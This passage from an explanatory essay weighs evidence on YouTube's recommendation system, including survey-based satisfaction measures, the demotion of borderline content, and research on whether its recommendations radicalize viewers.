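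They rated the tweets from Twitter's ranking only slightly higher than those from a plain chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological list by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking. The ranking therefore increased the time people spent without giving them much more of what they said they wanted, and it gave them less of what they wanted in political tweets.

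This is only indirect evidence about YouTube, because Twitter's ranking predicted types of engagement such as replies and reposts, while YouTube also uses surveys. Watching a video also takes more time than reading a tweet. But it shows that the gap Goodrow noticed in himself can appear across hundreds of people.

YouTube viewers can also object to a recommendation directly. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested how well this works, using automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as left-wing politics or militant atheism, so that its homepage would recommend more videos on that topic. It then tried one method of removing those recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 percent of them from the homepage. No method significantly affected the suggestions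 beside a playing video, although watching the 40 videos had not changed those much.

The button therefore worked, at least for accounts that used it persistently and did nothing else. But when Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, 44 percent did not know it existed. Those who had used it to remove recommendations rated it 3.42 out of 5 for effectiveness. In Goodrow's A/B experiments, fewer dismissals count in a change's favour. But many people who see a video they don't want will never dismiss it, so a low number of dismissals is weak evidence that they are satisfied.

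### What the surveys miss

Surveys have a similar problem, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 viewers liked a video and 1,000 did not, and that 10 percent of the first group answer the survey but only 2 percent of the second. YouTube would get 100 good ratings and 20 bad ones, and it would conclude that 83 percent of viewers were satisfied when the true figure was 50 percent. The answers that YouTube holds back to check its model would not reveal the mistake, because they also come from people who chose to respond. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Traverse, Potter and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Google researchers, addresses this problem.

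Predicting the missing survey answers partly brings back the problem that surveys were meant to solve. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) argues that most existing methods still use behaviour as a stand-in for satisfaction, and that the few survey answers are hard to align with the far larger volume of behavioural data. If a model learns that people who finish a video usually rate it highly, its predicted ratings will partly reflect watch time.

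Some effects also appear too late for a survey. A viewer surveyed the next day may already regret watching a film, but can't yet tell whether months of too little sleep will hurt their schoolwork. Even if it does, no single video may deserve a bad rating for that. Surveys also can't detect the change in tastes that worries Russell, because viewers answer after their tastes have changed and may sincerely give five stars. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues scored choices by people's original tastes, which is easy to do in a simulation but very hard with real viewers.

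Finally, YouTube surveys the person who watched the video, but the video may harm someone else. For example, a student can give five stars to a video that humiliates a classmate. Goodrow recognizes one version of this problem when he says YouTube should not recommend false videos merely because their viewers are satisfied.

Milli and colleagues found something similar when they re-ranked each user's tweets by what that user said they wanted. The new list contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranking. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from fewer tweets attacking the reader's own political side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a larger pool might have offered more civil ones.

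## Borderline content and the claim that recommendations radicalize viewers

Goodrow does not think YouTube should recommend everything that satisfies viewers. In the 2021 YouTube post, he wrote that clicks, watch time and surveys work well for music and entertainment. But someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, and YouTube still doesn't want to recommend it. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the best *Minecraft* video might be the one people most enjoy, but good journalism requires journalists and fact-checkers.

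For news and information, YouTube therefore uses a standard that does not come from the audience. It demotes borderline content, its term for videos, including some misinformation, that come close to breaking its rules. It promotes authoritative content, meaning news and information videos that it rates as expert and credible.

### How YouTube classifies videos

Human evaluators first assess videos against published guidelines. They judge how authoritative a video is by the expertise it requires, the reputation of the speaker and channel, and whether it delivers what it promises. They also judge whether it is borderline, based on whether it is inaccurate or deceptive, intolerant, or potentially harmful. Each video gets about nine opinions, according to YouGov, and certified experts such as doctors help with subjects like health.

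YouTube combines these opinions into scores and uses them to train classifiers, models that predict how the evaluators would judge a video. The classifiers then score every video on the site, which is far more than people could review. The recommendation system demotes any video classified as borderline. The higher a news video scores for authoritativeness, the more the system promotes it. If the classifiers are accurate, someone watching a video about a COVID-19 vaccine should see suggestions from established outlets and no misleading videos.

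Goodrow told Fridman that YouTube tells evaluators to be biased towards scientific consensus and demonstrated expertise. It tries to reduce other biases by sending the same video to several people with different backgrounds. He said YouTube takes no side between Ayn Rand and communism and only wants the people arguing for each to be credible. This standard is easier to apply to vaccines than to politics, where people also disagree about who is credible.

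Goodrow wrote that YouTube leaves borderline videos on the site because misinformation changes quickly and, unlike terrorism or child safety, often lacks a clear consensus. But evaluators also need some agreement to demote a video. The better argument for demotion is that wrongly demoting a video does less damage than wrongly removing it. When YouTube announced the policy in January 2019, it said demoted videos could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

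In *What's "Up Next"?* (2021), Matamoros-Fernández, Gray and colleagues checked the results from outside YouTube. From 7 March to 22 April 2020, they collected new videos about coronavirus, feminism and beauty each day and followed YouTube's suggestions for three steps. They found evidence that YouTube was boosting authoritative outlets, but it still recommended misleading videos. Their software had no viewing history, so they could not test what YouTube showed people who regularly watched such videos.

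### Warnings before 2019

YouTube was demoting some kinds of video years before its borderline policy. In 2011 it built classifiers to keep racy and violent videos out of recommendations. It began demoting tabloid videos in 2015, and a year later it began excluding videos likely to show children in risky situations. The borderline policy began in the United States in 2019 and by March 2021 covered every market where YouTube operates, according to a YouTube fact sheet.

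Some employees had wanted YouTube to limit recommendations of borderline videos sooner, according to Mark Bergen's *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant* (Bloomberg, 2019; reprinted in the Daily Herald), which drew on conversations with more than twenty current and former staff. Yonatan Zunger, a Google privacy engineer who left in 2016, had proposed keeping videos that were "close to the line" on the site but out of recommendations. YouTube rejected the proposal, then adopted much the same policy in 2019.

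In February 2018, a video calling survivors of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, "crisis actors" spread on YouTube's Trending page. Policy staff suggested limiting recommendations on that page to vetted news sources, but managers refused. Bergen concluded that YouTube's leaders had been unable or unwilling to act on such warnings because they feared reducing engagement (the views, time and interactions that videos attract).

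A YouTube spokeswoman denied that the company put engagement above everything else. She said it had focused on its content problems for two years and had made more than 30 policy changes in 2018. She added that its recommendations had used a "responsibility" measure that included survey answers since 2017. YouTube would not fully describe the measure.

Bergen relied heavily on anonymous sources, but Zunger spoke on the record. YouTube had been using classifiers to demote videos since 2011, so Zunger's idea was probably technically feasible in 2016. Bergen does not say whether any of the warnings reached Goodrow.

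### What YouTube's figures show

Goodrow's main evidence that the policy works is a 70 percent fall in US watch time on borderline videos that YouTube recommended from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. The drop is large, but it covers only one way of reaching the videos. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such recommendations supplied 30 of every 100 hours of borderline viewing, and subscriptions, searches and links from other sites supplied the rest. A 70 percent cut would reduce the 30 hours to 9, but the total would fall by only 21 percent.

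YouTube also decides which videos count as borderline. If its classifiers miss a borderline video, the system doesn't demote it and YouTube doesn't count it in the statistic. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* that nobody had independently checked the company's figures against people's actual viewing.

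In 2021 Goodrow wrote that borderline viewing from recommendations was "significantly below 1%", and that YouTube wanted it below 0.5 percent of all views. If people watch a billion hours a day, and borderline videos hold them for as long as other videos do, 0.5 percent would be five million hours a day. Comparing borderline views with all views makes the problem look smaller, because most viewing has nothing to do with news. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) found that news made up 11 percent of Americans' viewing, so 0.5 percent of all viewing would equal about a twentieth of news viewing.

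Goodrow also denies that borderline videos are especially engaging. He cites YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos, which eventually raised watch time. That result may not carry over to misinformation, because someone who regrets clicking on a shocking thumbnail may still enjoy watching conspiracy videos all evening.

His other evidence is that people upload many more flat-earth videos than videos saying the Earth is round, yet the flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average. Average views depend partly on how many people YouTube offers a video to. Suppose YouTube offers a flat-earth video to 1,000 people and 300 watch it, while it offers an astronomy video to 100,000 people and 10,000 watch it. The astronomy video gets about 33 times as many views, but people are three times as likely to watch the flat-earth video when it is offered to them.

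Goodrow adds that, according to surveys, borderline content satisfies only a very small portion of YouTube's viewers. This is less reassuring for a personalized system, which can look for those few viewers, than for one that recommends the same videos to everyone.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues found some evidence against Goodrow's claim. People engaged more strongly with far-right videos, and with "anti-woke" videos opposing progressive movements, than with other political videos. The median time spent on a far-right video rose from two minutes in 2016 to three in 2019. Far-right and borderline are different categories, but they overlap enough for these findings to cast doubt on his claim.

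Critics sometimes overstate the popularity of such videos too. Bergen reported that in early 2018 an employee grouped "alt-right" videos into a test category and found that its engagement ranked with that of music, sports and gaming. But in the browsing records that Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied, far-right videos made up 0.30 percent of viewing time in 2019 and anti-woke videos 1.02 percent. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the employee measured engagement per viewer or used a very broad definition. A YouTube spokeswoman told Bergen that "generally extreme content does not perform well on the platform". Gizmodo's *YouTube Says 'Extreme' Videos Don't Do Well* disputed her claim.

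### The case that YouTube radicalizes people

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in 2018 that YouTube promoted increasingly extreme videos to keep people watching, and that it might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". If more extreme videos hold some people's attention for longer, software that maximizes watch time will learn to recommend them to those people, and each video they watch will make the next suggestion more extreme. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* compares this to watching videos about taking up jogging and then getting suggestions about ultramarathons.

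Radicalization could also do serious harm without affecting most viewers. YouTube had almost two billion users by 2020, so radicalizing one in a thousand would have affected nearly two million people. An effect on so small a share could easily go unnoticed in an average across all viewers.

Chaslot, the former YouTube engineer, gathered early evidence on the eve of the 2016 US presidential election by collecting the videos YouTube recommended after searches for "Trump" and "Clinton". More than 80 percent of them favoured Trump, whichever name he started from (The Markup, 2022). This suggests a strong tilt, but it doesn't show that anyone's views changed, and YouTube may simply have had more popular pro-Trump videos than pro-Clinton ones to recommend.

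The best evidence that people moved towards extremes comes from Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*. They analysed more than 72 million comments on 349 channels, which included white supremacist "alt-right" channels, milder "alt-lite" ones and the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose group of academics and podcasters who discuss controversial subjects. About 40 percent of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on videos from the two milder groups. No more than 6 percent had started on the mainstream and alternative media channels used for comparison.

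Comments can show that people moved but not why, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a person who followed them at random. Starting from an alt-lite channel and following YouTube's suggested channels for five steps, this person came across an alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts. Following suggested videos almost never led to one. The researchers left out personalization, and they said their data did not support bold claims about the recommendation system.

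Goodrow wrote in 2021 that recent research had found that "YouTube recommendations aren't actually steering viewers towards extreme content". He said that the news and politics people watched reflected preferences they also showed elsewhere online.

### What happens to ordinary viewers

For people with no prior interest in extreme videos, most of the research supports Goodrow. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports that Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev examined recommendations among about 800 political channels and found that YouTube favoured mainstream and politically neutral ones. Like Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, they studied recommendations that were not personalised using a viewer's history.

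Chen, Nyhan and colleagues avoided that problem by recording what YouTube showed to 1,181 Americans, and what they watched, between July and December 2020. They counted a "rabbit hole" when someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. This happened to 3 percent of participants and accounted for 0.01 percent of video visits. Only 1 percent of participants reached an extremist channel this way, rather than an "alternative" one such as Joe Rogan's.

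In autumn 2020, the Brookings researchers gave each of 527 YouTube users a starting video and a rule to follow for 20 steps, such as always clicking on the third suggestion, so that the users didn't choose the videos themselves. Everyone's suggestions drifted slightly to the right, but only 14 people, or about 3 percent, ended up with a narrow and extreme set. Because YouTube has more than 250 million users in the United States, 3 percent could still be over seven million people. However, a single suggested video may have very little effect on someone's opinions.

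In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of recommendations on opinions experimentally and found that it was limited. This counts against the idea that a few slanted recommendations quickly polarize people, but critics are mainly concerned with the effects of months or years of viewing.

### People who already watch extreme videos

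YouTube does recommend extreme videos to people who already watch them. When participants in the study by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues watched a video from an extremist channel, 54 percent of the suggestions beside it came from extremist or alternative channels. Of the suggestions they followed, 74 percent came from those channels, so viewers chose them more often than they would have by picking at random.

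About 0.6 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels. Participants who had expressed more hostility to women in a survey two years earlier spent more time on these channels. About half of the views came from outside YouTube, for instance through links on social media. These viewers were therefore often looking for the videos, although YouTube made it easier to find more of them. Pixel Envy's *Nuance in the YouTube Rabbit Hole*, a commentary on the research, argues that YouTube should stop recommending such channels to anyone.

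To find out whether recommendations make such viewing more extreme, researchers need to know what people would have watched without them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* with automated accounts that copied 125 real viewing histories, most of them from people whose news viewing was largely far-right. For each history, four accounts watched the same first 60 videos. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed only YouTube's recommendations. Of these three, one chose the top suggestion beside the video, one chose a random suggestion beside the video, and one chose a random suggestion from the homepage.

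On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the account that copied the person. The difference was largest for people who watched the most far-right videos. In another test, accounts with far-right histories switched to moderate videos. After about 30 of these, far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the sidebar, though a few remained on the homepage after 90.

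This experiment is the strongest evidence for Goodrow, because it compares recommendations with what people actually watched. But earlier recommendations had helped to shape those viewing histories. The automated accounts also clicked by rule, whereas a person drawn to extreme videos can pick the most extreme one from every list. The experiment shows that YouTube does not push a passive viewer further right, but it is less informative about what happens when a viewer seeks out such videos and the viewer's choices and the recommendations influence each other for years.

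Recommendations may also affect which videos people make. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) studies both the supply of extreme videos and the demand for them, and treats the platform's incentives as an influence on both. If extreme videos attract a loyal audience, creators have a reason to make more of them, and experiments that use only existing videos will miss that effect.

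### The years before 2019

Most of these studies tested YouTube after it began demoting borderline content. Even Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, whose comment data go back to the 2000s, collected their recommendations in mid-2019. Favorable results from later years may show that the demotion worked, in which case they are little evidence about the earlier system. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that, as far as they know, nobody can recreate that system to test it. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues add that the people most open to radicalization may already have been radicalized before 2019.

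The best evidence on the earlier period comes from the first study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, who used the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. They found no trend towards more extreme videos within a viewing session. The far-right audience stayed small and shrank slightly after a peak in late 2016, although far-right videos' share of viewing time nearly doubled over the four years. People who watched these videos also visited far-right websites.

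These findings make mass radicalization by recommendation unlikely even before 2019. They don't rule out harm to a small group, because the records cover what people watched but not what YouTube recommended, and a gradual change over months might not show up within a single session. The records also start in 2016, four years after YouTube began optimizing for watch time. Goodrow's denial is well supported for ordinary viewers in 2021, when he made it, but much less so for the years when YouTube prioritized its billion-hour goal. YouTube ran its own A/B experiments throughout that period, so it may have better evidence than anyone outside the company.

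### Whether the demotion policy still applies

In June 2025 the *New York Times* reported that YouTube had loosened its moderation by telling reviewers to leave up some rule-breaking videos if they considered them to be in the public interest. The change affected which videos YouTube removes and did not in itself end the demotion of borderline ones. Demotion now matters more, because YouTube relies on its classifiers to limit the spread of some videos it would once have deleted.

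It is unclear whether YouTube still demotes them as strictly as before. Its figures of 70 percent and 0.5 percent date from 2021 or earlier, and the audits described here use data from before the rules changed. A company can also weaken a demotion policy without announcing it by changing the evaluators' guidelines or the score at which a video counts as borderline.
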